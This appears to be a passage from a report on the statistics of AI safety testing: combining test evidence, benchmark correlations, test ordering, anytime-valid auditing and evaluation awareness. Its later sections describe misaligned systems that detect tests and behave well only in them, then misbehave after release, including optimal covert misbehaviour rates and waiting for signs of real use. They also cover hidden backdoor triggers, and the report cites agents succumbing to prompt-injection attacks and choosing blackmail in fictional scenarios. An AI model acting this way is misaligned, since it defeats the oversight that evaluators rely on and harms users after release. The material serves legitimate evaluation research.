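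When two safety claims tend to be true together, confidence that both are true is higher than if they were independent. Suppose the evaluator is 95% confident that the assistant is safe in ordinary use and 90% confident that it resists people who try to trick it. Confidence in both claims is 85.5% if they are independent, and can rise to 90% if they tend to be true together. But when two tests support a single claim, a tendency to pass together makes the combined evidence weaker.

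Bayes' rule multiplies odds, and multiplying probabilities instead can give absurd results. In the two-test example, a benign pass alone gives 70% confidence that the assistant is acceptable, and an adversarial pass alone gives 82%. Multiplying these gives 58%, which would mean that passing a second test lowered confidence. Multiplying the chances that the assistant is unsafe, 30% and 18%, is better but gives 5.4%, when the correct figure for independent passes is 8.6%.

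Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of doubtful independence also seems too harsh. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by a 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse enough, which gives 89.5%, less than testing alone. But even if the methods overlap completely, the testing result still stands. Weighting the independent and overlapping cases by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

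*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) separates belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and uses different operations to combine independent and dependent evidence. For example, 18 favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If two such bodies of evidence are independent, combining them is like having 36 observations, and uncertainty falls to 0.05. If they are dependent, the method averages them, and uncertainty stays at 0.1. The evaluator still has to judge which operation fits, and partly overlapping test sets fall somewhere between the two cases.

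### Correlations between benchmarks

Researchers have measured how often models that do well on one safety benchmark do well on another. Early work looked for a link between safety scores and general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave chat models a capability score based on tests of knowledge and reasoning. This score correlated at 0.79 with MT-Bench and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena, which both measure how well people like a model's answers and which developers had used as evidence of alignment. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the supposed alignment measures were hardly distinct from capability benchmarks.

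Later studies found more varied results. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain many correlations. Across 134 models and eight benchmarks, three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation.

Refusal strictness looks like the shared habit described earlier. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model can therefore do well on both refusal benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind. Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01).

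But the benchmarks in each factor are also scored in similar ways. The four in the refusal group all use language models as judges. The two in the contextual-harm group are the only ones scored by searching for set phrases, and the two in the truthfulness group use smaller trained scoring models. Some of what looks like a shared trait may therefore come from the scoring.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found stronger signs of this. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by subject. Safety benchmarks on the same subject often ranked the models quite differently. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing an LLM judge predicted similar rankings (regression coefficient 0.53), but sharing a subject did not (−0.06). One multiple-choice refusal test behaved more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal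 tests with LLM judges.

The judge may not be the whole explanation, since LLM-judged benchmarks also ask for free text. But free text alone probably doesn't explain the pattern, because results on free-text benchmarks scored by exact match were not clearly different from those on the multiple-choice ones.

These correlations can depend heavily on the choice of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) first compared seven models on two safety benchmarks for AI agents. One measures how often a model recognises harmless records of agents' actions as harmless, and the other measures how far it goes along with harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models it was +0.02, and it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which single developer's models were dropped. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a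 correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

General ability can help or hurt an agent's safety score. In the same study, models with more knowledge completed more ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were also more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (0.44). Among the four agent frameworks that Feng and colleagues tested, attacks through the user's messages succeeded more often against those that completed more ordinary tasks.

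| Agent framework | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks through user messages that succeeded | Attacks through messages and tool results that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80.1% | 95.2% | 93.1% |
| Hermes | 74.8% | 93.4% | 97.8% |
| Codex | 69.1% | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| OpenClaw | 58.0% | 82.8% | 89.1% |

The order is the same in the first two columns of results, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24. It changes when the attacker can also tamper with what the agent's tools return. Runs that failed for technical reasons count against the agent in every column, so an unreliable setup would lower both kinds of score. A real link is still plausible, because a test can record harm only after an agent completes a harmful task. An unsafe but clumsy agent might therefore pass both benign and adversarial tests, then fail both after an upgrade that only made it more competent.

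### Why these correlations are not enough

None of these studies measures the dependence separately for safe and unsafe models. A correlation across all models mixes that dependence with the effect of safety on both results. In the two-test example, the correlation is 0.41 when half of the assistants are acceptable and passes are independent, and 0.39 when 90% are acceptable and the unsafe assistants' passes coincide. An evaluator couldn't tell from either figure whether the adversarial pass was worth 2.2 bits or 1 bit.

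A negative correlation isn't direct evidence that two safety tests complement each other either. If one benchmark rewards refusing and another rewards answering, models that score higher on one will score lower on the other, but this doesn't show whether the two tests catch different unsafe systems.

To measure conditional dependence, the evaluator has to run both tests on many systems known to be unsafe and count how many pass both. An 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 18% from one of 8% requires about 60 unsafe assistants. If the adversarial test is a $2,600 campaign, running it on all 60 would cost $156,000. The assistants would also need different faults, since 60 assistants with the teaspoon fault would show only how the tests handle that fault.

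Without such data, the evaluator can still report an upper limit on the chance that the assistant is unsafe. Only 200 of the 1,000 unsafe assistants pass the adversarial test, so at most 200 can pass both. An assistant that passes both therefore has at most about a 19% chance of being unsafe, however strongly the two results depend on each other. To report 8.6% instead, the evaluator has to explain why the two tests are unlikely to miss the same faults, for example because they use different judges and take their questions from different sources.

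## Choosing the next test and deciding when to stop

The value of the next test depends on which tests the medicines assistant has already passed. In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 unsafe assistants and 950 of 1,000 acceptable ones passed the benign set. Suppose 90% of those 400 and 98% of those 950 would also pass a second, similar benign set. A second pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.98, or 0.92, and adds only 0.12 bits of evidence. A pass on the adversarial set would add 1 bit, as in the earlier case where the unsafe assistants' passes coincide.

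### What another test is worth

The adversarial set is the better purchase if it costs less than about eight times as much as the benign set. The table compares a benign set of 520 questions with a fixed attack set, assumed to cost $300, and an adaptive campaign with the same pass rates.

| Next test | Price | Bits if the assistant passes | Bits per $1,000 | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
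| Second benign set | $78 | 0.12 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| Fixed attack set | $300 | 1 | 3.3 | 23% |
| Adaptive campaign | $2,600 | 1 | 0.4 | 23% |

The attack set gives the most information for the resources it uses, followed by the benign set and then the campaign. The order of the last two can change after each pass, because benign questions miss a growing share of the unsafe assistants that remain. Once another benign set would add less than 0.03 bits, the campaign is the better choice of the two.

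More testing is worthwhile only if the results could change the decision. Suppose again that an unsafe release is five times as bad as a needless delay, so the odds of "unsafe" must fall to 0.2 before release. After one benign pass, the odds are 400 to 950, or 0.42. A pass on the attack set would lower them to 0.21, and a second benign pass would lower them to 0.39, so neither test alone could justify release. If the second benign set is as informative after the attack set as before it, passing both would lower the odds to 0.19, which is enough to justify release.

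An evaluator who considers one test at a time would therefore stop too early. But running both tests also gains little. Among the 1,350 assistants that passed the first set, releasing those that pass both new tests would prevent 838 needless delays and cause 162 unsafe releases, which are as bad as 810 delays. The net saving is 28 delays, or about 0.02 per assistant. Spending $378 per assistant on the two tests makes sense only if a needless delay costs more than about $18,000.

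*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows that planning one step at a time can require far more tests than planning ahead. In a version of its example with 1,024 possible answers, a preliminary test gives no information about the answer but shows how to read ten other tests, each of which then halves the remaining possibilities. The best plan takes these 11 tests. Someone who always picks the test that gives the most immediate information has no reason to run the preliminary one and needs more than 500 tests on average.

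A cheap benign test can serve the same purpose. For example, it can show whether the assistant reads a "5" with no unit as millilitres or milligrams. An expensive tester can use the answer to decide which trap to set, though it doesn't show whether the assistant is safe.

Golovin and colleagues propose a better rule. The evaluator lists every pair of possibilities that call for different decisions, weights each pair by the product of their probabilities, and picks the test expected to eliminate the most weight per dollar. The rule's expected cost is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best plan, where p is the probability of the least likely possibility. If p is 1%, the factor is about ten, so the guarantee is loose. The rule also requires a list of possible faults and how each would affect every test. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) gives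 guarantees for a related rule when the tests are correlated and their results noisy.

### Which test should come first

If the assistant must pass every test to be released, testing can stop at the first failure, which saves the cost of the remaining tests. When the tests are independent, the cheapest order on average runs them from the lowest to the highest ratio of cost to chance of failure. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (Tan and Nagarajan, 2026) traces this rule to work on quality engineering around 1960.

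Before any testing, 32.5% of the 2,000 assistants would fail the first benign set and 45% would fail a campaign. Dividing each test's cost by its failure rate gives $240 for the benign set and about $5,800 for the campaign, so the benign set should come first. Testing then costs an average of $1,833 per assistant, compared with $2,643 in the other order. With only two tests, these averages don't depend on how the results are correlated, because the second test is run only if the assistant passes the first.

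With three or more tests, correlation does affect the best order. Suppose benign set A catches 60 of 100 unsafe assistants, benign set B catches 55 and attack set C catches 40, all at the same price. If C catches 25 of the 40 assistants that A missed and B catches only 5, C should come after A, even though B catches more overall. The order A, C, B takes an average of 1.55 tests per unsafe assistant, compared with 1.75 for A, B, C.

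This is an example of a general rule, which is to run the test most likely to fail given that all the earlier ones passed. *Stochastic Function Certification with Correlations* (Ghuge, Moondra and Singh, 2026) cites earlier proofs that, when all tests take equal effort, this rule needs on average at most four times as many tests as the best order, however the results are correlated. No fast method can guarantee a factor below four in every case unless P equals NP. Ghuge and colleagues prove that the factor falls to two when failures tend to exclude one another, as they do when each test catches a different kind of fault.

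To use the rule, the evaluator has to know how the tests overlap. Stopping at the first failure saves money but leaves no record of what the other tests would have found. In *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies*, Chen and Al Kontar (2025) show that these gaps can bias later estimates of the correlations between tests. They recommend running every test on the first several systems, then using the results to fix an order. A developer with many versions to test could do this, but an outside evaluator with one assistant probably can't.

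Shared costs can also change the best order for tests. Harris, Nagarajan and Tan (2025), in *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs*, find that the usual greedy order can do badly when running tests together costs less than running them separately. If a pharmacist charges for a full day, it may be best to have several test sets ready at once, even though an early failure would make some of them unnecessary.

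### How checking the results can mislead

Under the rule for a clean result, an assistant with a harm rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 questions. If the evaluator restarts the count after every failure and stops at the first run of 3,000 passes, the same assistant is certain to pass eventually. This takes about 19,000 questions on average, which cost less than $2,900.

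P-values have a similar problem. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis being tested is true. Someone who checks it after every observation, and stops when it drops below 5%, will eventually reject the hypothesis even if it is true. Choosing questions in response to results causes a different problem. If the evaluator finds one wrong teaspoon conversion and asks forty more spoon questions, the failure rate no longer describes ordinary use.

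Likelihood ratios are less vulnerable to early stopping if the evaluator counts every result, including the failures before a lucky run. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) cites the principle that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on why data collection ended. But *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, warns that this holds only under certain conditions on the hypotheses and starting beliefs. When each hypothesis is a single harm rate, as in the earlier examples, an unsafe assistant has at most a 10% chance of ever producing a ratio of 0.1 or lower, however often the evaluator checks.

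### Two hypotheses and a series of bets

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to evaluators who choose each test after seeing the previous result. The method tests two hypotheses.

The hypothesis about the model is that no sizeable group of inputs falls below a standard. For the medicines assistant, this might be that every group making up at least 1% of dosing questions gets safe answers at least 95% of the time. Rejecting this hypothesis means the assistant has a weakness. The hypothesis about the auditor is that their search strategy will settle on groups below the standard within a budget of m tests. Rejecting that hypothesis means the assistant has passed this particular audit.

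The auditor tests the model's hypothesis by betting against it, starting with an imaginary stake of 1. Before asking each question, the auditor chooses a group, draws the question from it at random and bets on how often the assistant fails in that group. The bet pays off if the assistant fails more often than the standard allows. The accumulated wealth measures the evidence against the hypothesis.

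Suppose the auditor suspects that half of all spoon questions get dangerous answers. Each result multiplies the wealth by the probability of that result under the auditor's suspicion, divided by its probability at the standard. A safe answer multiplies the wealth by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and a dangerous one by 0.5/0.05, or 10. If the assistant exactly meets the standard, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 0.53 + 0.05 × 10 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain.

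| Spoon question | Answer | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | Dangerous | 10 | 5.3 |
| 3 | Safe | 0.53 | 2.8 |
| 4 | Dangerous | 10 | 27.7 |

This running wealth is an e-process, meaning that it is never negative and, if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the auditor stops. The wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an auditor who stops and rejects the hypothesis at 20 has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it wrongly, whichever groups they chose. In this example, the auditor can reject the hypothesis after four questions.

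The guarantee depends on each question being a fresh draw from its group, so a whole adaptive campaign still counts as one observation.

Safe answers early on make the test take longer. If the auditor makes the same bet on ten questions about adults' tablets, and all ten answers are safe, the wealth falls to 0.0016. Reaching 20 from there would take about 11 spoon questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing the stake among bets that start at different times. A bet that starts at the eleventh question with a fiftieth of the stake would need about eight spoon questions to reach 20. They also let the auditor update the suspected failure rate from earlier results.

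Auditors can also run separate bets on several kinds of test and combine them. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways of doing this. Multiplying the wealths works well when many tests show a problem. Averaging them is better when only a few do, and it remains valid when the results depend on one another, as benign and adversarial results often do. If one of 20 bets has reached a wealth of 400 and the others have each fallen to 0.8, the average is about 21 but the product is only about 6.

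### What it takes to pass

To show that the assistant has passed, the auditor bets that the chosen groups meet the standard. The auditor can't start betting until the budget m is nearly used up, because the strategy might still find a weakness on its last permitted test. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no valid method is more likely to correctly declare a pass than to wrongly declare one.

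Suppose m is 40 and the auditor bets that 99% of answers in the chosen groups are safe. Each safe answer multiplies the wealth by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so the wealth reaches 20 after 73 safe answers in a row. The assistant therefore needs at least 112 questions to pass, compared with four to reveal the spoon fault. One dangerous answer divides the wealth by five and adds about 39 questions to the number needed to pass.

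Passing certifies the system only if the auditor's strategy is consistent, meaning that it would eventually settle on failing groups if any exist. With such a strategy, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit, and a pass then means that no sizeable group falls below the standard. Random sampling combined with a model that learns which questions fail can satisfy this condition. A tester who never thinks of spoons doesn't satisfy it, however long the search lasts. Even a consistent strategy may not have found the weakness after 40 tests, so the theorem doesn't show that a system that passes at that budget meets the standard.

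A certified assistant could still have a high harm rate. If it gave dangerous answers to 1 in 25 questions of every kind, it would meet the 95% standard but have 40 times the harm rate that the developer claims. The mixed-up medicine names affect 1 question in 10,000, so a group making up at least 1% of questions could contain all of them and still meet the standard. Ruling out rare harms also takes many tests with betting. If the standard is 1 failure in 1,000, even an auditor who bets that the assistant never fails needs 2,995 passes, almost as many as the 3,000 required by the rule of three.

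### How the method performed

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 448 graduate-level science questions, using simulated results in which a model did worse on chemistry. The standard was 85% correct, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. An auditor that already knew where the weakness was could reject the hypothesis that the model met the standard after as few as 15 to 25 questions. Among auditors without that knowledge, the most successful was an adaptive one that learned the failure rate and divided its stake among different starting times.

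In 100 repetitions with a simulated model that had no weakness, none of the methods reported one. But auditors that followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed models that did have a weakness. The better auditors needed many more questions to pass a sound model, because they kept choosing its hardest cases. Changing the budget m from 40 to 10 or 70 made little difference to how the methods compared.

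The team also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. With the standard set at 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weaker categories, and the same betting method did best. An auditor given the weak categories in advance was faster still.

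These results support using expert knowledge to choose the groups, but every auditor in the experiments was automated. The failures were also far more common than the harms that most safety claims address, and detecting those harms would take many more than 20 observations.

### Rules for stopping

It helps to agree on three possible verdicts before testing starts. The evaluator accepts the claim if the evidence for it reaches the level required for release, rejects it if the evidence against it reaches an agreed level, and calls it "unresolved" if the money runs out first. The limits below are examples.

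| Claim | Accept | Reject | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate below 1 in 1,000 | Likelihood ratio falls to 0.1 | Ratio rises to 10 | Neither after 25,000 questions |
| Fewer than one in ten attackers succeed | 29 campaigns with no break | Breaks in the first two campaigns, or in three of the first six | Neither when the money runs out |
| No group of at least 1% falls below 95% | Wealth in favour of a pass reaches 20, and the auditor reliably finds planted faults | Wealth against the model reaches 20 | Neither after 250 questions |

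For the harm-rate claim, suppose an acceptable assistant fails once in 2,000 questions. The rule takes an average of about 13,000 questions if the assistant is acceptable and 11,000 if its failure rate is exactly at the limit. A fixed sample with similar error rates would need more than 20,000. Some assistants will need many more questions than average, so the rule needs a maximum.

The requirement of 29 campaigns comes from betting that attackers never succeed. With that bet, one break reduces the wealth to zero, so the evaluator can no longer accept the claim. An evaluator who instead bets on a 2% success rate needs 36 campaigns without a break, but can still accept the claim after one break if 55 other campaigns produce none. The evaluator has to choose the bet before seeing the results.

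An unresolved verdict shouldn't count as a pass. The assistant stays on hold, but the evaluator can resume testing with the same wealth if more money arrives. The developer can also make a narrower claim, though if the old results suggested that claim, the evaluator should test it on fresh questions.

Stopping when an estimate looks precise works less well for rare harms. Pilditch built a tool for AISI that stops testing once the range of plausible rates is narrow enough (5 percentage points in these tests). In nine tests with about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% and changed the average score very little. But on simulated data where successes were rare, the full data gave a rate of 0.65%, and the tool without its safeguard for low rates stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 trials and estimated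 0.8%, which is still far too coarse for checking a limit of 0.1%. Pilditch also warns that choosing questions based on earlier results may invalidate these stopping decisions.

### When a weak auditor finds nothing

If a weak auditor finds no faults, that is little evidence that the assistant has none. The strength of the evidence depends on the auditor's detection rate, which the evaluator can measure by planting known faults, much like positive controls.

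*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports that a language model found planted flaws in 96% of blinded runs, using only questions and answers. The three runs on each flawed model always agreed, so the auditor succeeded on 23 of 24 models. If it also raised false alarms on 5% of sound systems, finding nothing would provide about 4.6 bits of evidence that a system is acceptable, or 2.4 bits using a cautious lower bound on the detection rate. The instructions named the kinds of flaw to look for, so these figures don't apply to flaws nobody has thought of.

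An auditor's detection rate can also vary by type of fault. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model sent up to 150 test requests to each network. It found all four cases where the network relied on a misleading factor and the one case of drift, but only one of three hidden triggers, which cause failures in a narrow range of inputs. If its true detection rate for triggers is one in three, an audit that finds no trigger provides less than 0.6 bits of evidence that there is none.

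### Getting more from fewer queries

Adaptive choice can also reduce the number of queries needed for an estimate. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between how well a system ranks cases from one social group and how well it ranks cases from another. Their method trains two stand-in models that both fit the answers so far, one with the largest gap it can find and one with the smallest. It then queries the real system on the cases where the two models disagree most. The range between the two gaps narrows as answers accumulate.

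On a hate-speech detector with a deliberately added bias, the method needed an average of 144 queries to reduce the error to 0.02, compared with 5,956 for stratified sampling. On a commercial model that identified people's professions from their biographies, it needed 340 queries, compared with 1,748 for stratified sampling. The advantage was much smaller with a looser target of 0.05, at 148 queries compared with 212 on the biographies.

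These audits started with about 50,000 cases that already had correct answers and group labels, so the method reduced the number of queries but not the amount of labelling. The researchers also knew the true gap, so they could see when the error had reached the target. An evaluator who doesn't know the gap would have to rely on the range between the two stand-in models to decide when to stop. Unlike an adversarial campaign, the method does not search for rare dangerous answers.

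For the medicines assistant, saving the pharmacist's time may be more useful than saving queries. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) has LLM judges grade every case and uses earlier results to decide which ones a person should check. Its bounds remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. The person has to check an initial batch at a fixed rate to provide the first data on where the judges go wrong.

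## Checking whether the system behaves differently because it is being tested

A clean result supports a safety claim only if the assistant would behave the same way outside the test. It may not if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. For example, an assistant might recheck every dose when a prompt looks like an exam question, but not when a parent types a question in a hurry.

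### One cause behind every result

When tests share a judge, their results are conditionally dependent, but the evaluator can replace the judge. Evaluation awareness is harder to remove because it can affect every test that the model recognises as a test, whether benign or adversarial, no matter who grades the answers.

Suppose 5% of unsafe assistants would recognise every test in the evaluator's plan and behave well throughout. Like a judge's blind spot, this limits the evidence that any number of tests can provide. The likelihood ratio for a clean record can't fall below 0.05, so the record provides at most 4.3 bits of evidence that the assistant is safe. The earlier example, where an unsafe release was 100 times as bad as a delay, required a ratio of 0.01. The evaluator would therefore need separate evidence that fewer than 1% of unsafe assistants recognise the tests and behave well in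 them.

Evaluation awareness matters only for behaviour that a model can change. An assistant that can't convert teaspoons will get the conversion wrong in a test too. Awareness is a bigger problem for claims that a model refuses harmful requests, checks facts or avoids shortcuts.

### Three models of a misaligned system

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out how much evidence of safety a clean result provides when a system's behaviour may depend on whether it is being tested. In the paper's example, there is a 50% chance before testing that a coding assistant is misaligned and favours insecure code. A company gives the assistant 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never produces insecure code. Customers then use it 10,000 times.

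The models apply to a system that acts as if it were choosing a strategy, even if it has no intentions. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. In another of the paper's examples, researchers tried to stop digital organisms from replicating quickly by checking their replication rates in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the other episodes.

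| How the misaligned system behaves | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Odds of misalignment after a pass | Expected harms in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves independently 1% of the time | 0.004% | Below 1 to 20,000 | 100 |
| Recognises every test and behaves well in it | 100% | 1 to 1, as before | Up to 10,000 |
| Can't tell tests from use, and misbehaves at the rate that suits it best | 37% | 0.37 to 1 | 10 |

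In the last row, the system has to use the same rate of misbehaviour, p, in tests and in use. A high rate makes it likely to fail a test, and a low rate wastes opportunities after release. If only misbehaviour in real use has any value to the system, the best rate maximises

(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p

The maximum is at p = 1/1,001. The system then passes with probability (1,000/1,001)^1,000, or 37%, and misbehaves about ten times after release. A clean result provides only 1.4 bits of evidence and lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to 27%.

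With 10,000 tests instead, the system's best rate would fall to about 1 in 10,000. It would still pass 37% of the time, so it would be no easier to catch, but it would cause about one harm in 10,000 uses instead of ten. Tests that a system can't recognise can therefore reduce harm even when they don't expose the system.

The 37% depends on the assumption that the system neither gains nor loses by behaving well in real use. Let u be the value to the system of one well-behaved use, where one misbehaved use is worth 1. The best rate is then

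p = 1 − [1/(1 − u)] × (1,000/1,001)

or zero if this is negative. If behaving well costs the system slightly (u = −0.01), its best rate is 1.1% and its chance of passing falls to about 1 in 57,000. If behaving well is worth a thousandth as much as misbehaving (u = 0.001), its best rate is zero, and it is harmless in use as well as in tests.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, prove more general versions of these results. If a misaligned system would rather stay unreleased than behave well, enough tests that it cannot recognise as tests can screen it out almost perfectly. If it would rather behave well and be released, testing can make it behave well all the time. Nobody knows which preferences a real system would have, so the 37% is an illustration rather than a forecast.

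### When a few giveaways are enough

Kovařík and colleagues also consider tests that are only partly disguised. Most inputs reveal nothing about whether they are tests, but a few contain a detail that could appear only in a test or only in real use. For the medicines assistant, a prescription number that the pharmacy's live database confirms might indicate real use.

A misaligned system does best to behave well when it sees a giveaway of a test and misbehave when it sees a giveaway of real use. When it sees neither, its best choice depends on which giveaways are common. If real use often contains giveaways, an input without one is probably a test. The system does best to behave well until it sees a giveaway of real use, so it passes every test. If 1% of real uses contain a giveaway, it will cause about 100 harms in 10,000 uses, no matter how many tests it passed beforehand.

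Even rare giveaways can make waiting the system's best strategy. Under the same assumptions as the 37% example, with no giveaways in the tests, waiting is best if more than about 1 in 1,000 real uses contain one. If the company runs 10,000 tests, that threshold drops to about 1 in 10,000. Adding tests can therefore make a system more cautious without making it easier to catch.

Running more tests helps if the tests usually contain signs that they are tests and real use doesn't. A test without these signs looks like real use, so the system misbehaves. If 1 test in 2,000 lacks them, 1,000 tests have a 39% chance of catching the misbehavior and 2,000 have a 63% chance.

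Chen and colleagues prove that a large number of tests can still screen out misaligned systems when signals only partly reveal whether a task is real. The signals that Kovařík and colleagues describe are more dangerous because they are conclusive. An evaluator should therefore look for anything that occurs in real use but never in the tests, such as returning customers or replies from live databases.

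### Rare triggers and access to a model's internals

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that misbehave only on certain inputs, called triggers, and answer all others exactly as a safe model would. Triggers are rare in tests but may be common in use, and a black-box evaluator, who sees only inputs and outputs, doesn't know what they are.

If a model is unsafe only when its input contains a trigger, no analysis of tests without the trigger can distinguish it from a safe model. When triggers make up 1 in 1,000 test inputs, the rule of three gives about 3,000 random tests for a 95% chance of including at least one. When they make up one in a million, the same number of tests has a 0.3% chance.

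Choosing tests adaptively doesn't help in the worst case, where the triggers are scattered without any pattern. If triggers make up a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that m tests hit one is at most mε, whatever the tester's strategy. Srivastava also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trigger can work like a secret key that no feasible amount of testing would find. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and the paper doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models.

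An evaluator with access to a model's internals could look for the trigger's effect directly instead of waiting for a harmful answer. Suppose a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, detects 80% of active triggers and raises a false alarm on 5% of other inputs. If triggers are active in 10% of real uses, the probe will flag 12.5% of all uses. The correction used earlier for LLM judges recovers the true rate: (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 10%.

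Part of this advantage comes from better data, because Srivastava lets the evaluator with internal access use samples from deployment, which the black-box evaluators don't have. If the tests never activate the trigger, a probe that detects active triggers will also miss it.

Srivastava's formula for the number of samples needed to estimate the overall risk is also unreliable, because it depends on a faulty correction for the probe's errors. Suppose a model is equally harmful with and without the trigger, and the probe correctly classifies 90% of ordinary inputs and 70% of triggered ones. The correction would then overstate the harm on triggered inputs by a third.

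### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

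The researchers asked the models outright whether each conversation was a test, so these scores measure how well models can recognise tests when prompted, not how often they do so on their own. The models also mistook many real conversations for tests. In a separate experiment on real coding sessions, the session was judged to be a test in between 41% and 60% of answers, depending on which family of models had taken part in it.

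A low AUROC wouldn't rule out the waiting strategy. A model that recognises 1% of real conversations with certainty and guesses about the rest would have an AUROC of only 0.505. It could still pass every test and then misbehave in about 100 of every 10,000 real conversations.

Models don't seem to recognise adversarial tests consistently more often than benign ones. The table averages the answers three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave about some of the test sets.

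| Test set | Content | Answers calling it a test |
|---|---|---|
| Petri | Artificial conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour | 83% |
| SWE-bench | Programming tasks | 84% |
| StrongReject | Harmful requests | 89% |
| MMMLU | Questions on many academic subjects | 94% |
| BrowseComp | Questions that require web research | 100% |

How recognisable a test is may depend more on its format than on whether it is adversarial. Petri's long adversarial conversations were less recognisable as tests than the short academic questions, but each set supplied only about 20 to 50 transcripts per model. None of these sets is a random sample of ordinary use, so the table can't show how recognisable the best benign tests would be.

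Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness without asking the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes of internal activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

A model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. They also cite a study in which models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of it.

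### How far behaviour changes

A model may recognise a test without behaving any differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. It cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and got higher safety scores. The requests themselves could explain part of this link, since a blunt request for a poison recipe is likely to be refused and also looks like a test.

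Experiments that change only the cue avoid this problem. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested four models on prompts in English and five Indian languages, with and without a cue that signalled a safety evaluation. The cue raised refusals of harmful prompts by an average of 13.8 percentage points and refusals of benign prompts by 3.9 points. Refusals also rose with a cue that didn't contain the words "test" or "evaluation".

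A shift of that size could seriously distort an adversarial result. If an assistant refuses 76% of harmful requests in real use but 90% in a recognisable test, the test will show a failure rate of 10% instead of 24%. Refusal rates changed less on benign prompts, which suggests that benign tests are less distorted, but this doesn't show whether a model also calculates doses more carefully when tested.

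Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. This result is compatible with the cue experiment, because a model may respond to a cue without mentioning it, or mention a test without changing its answer.

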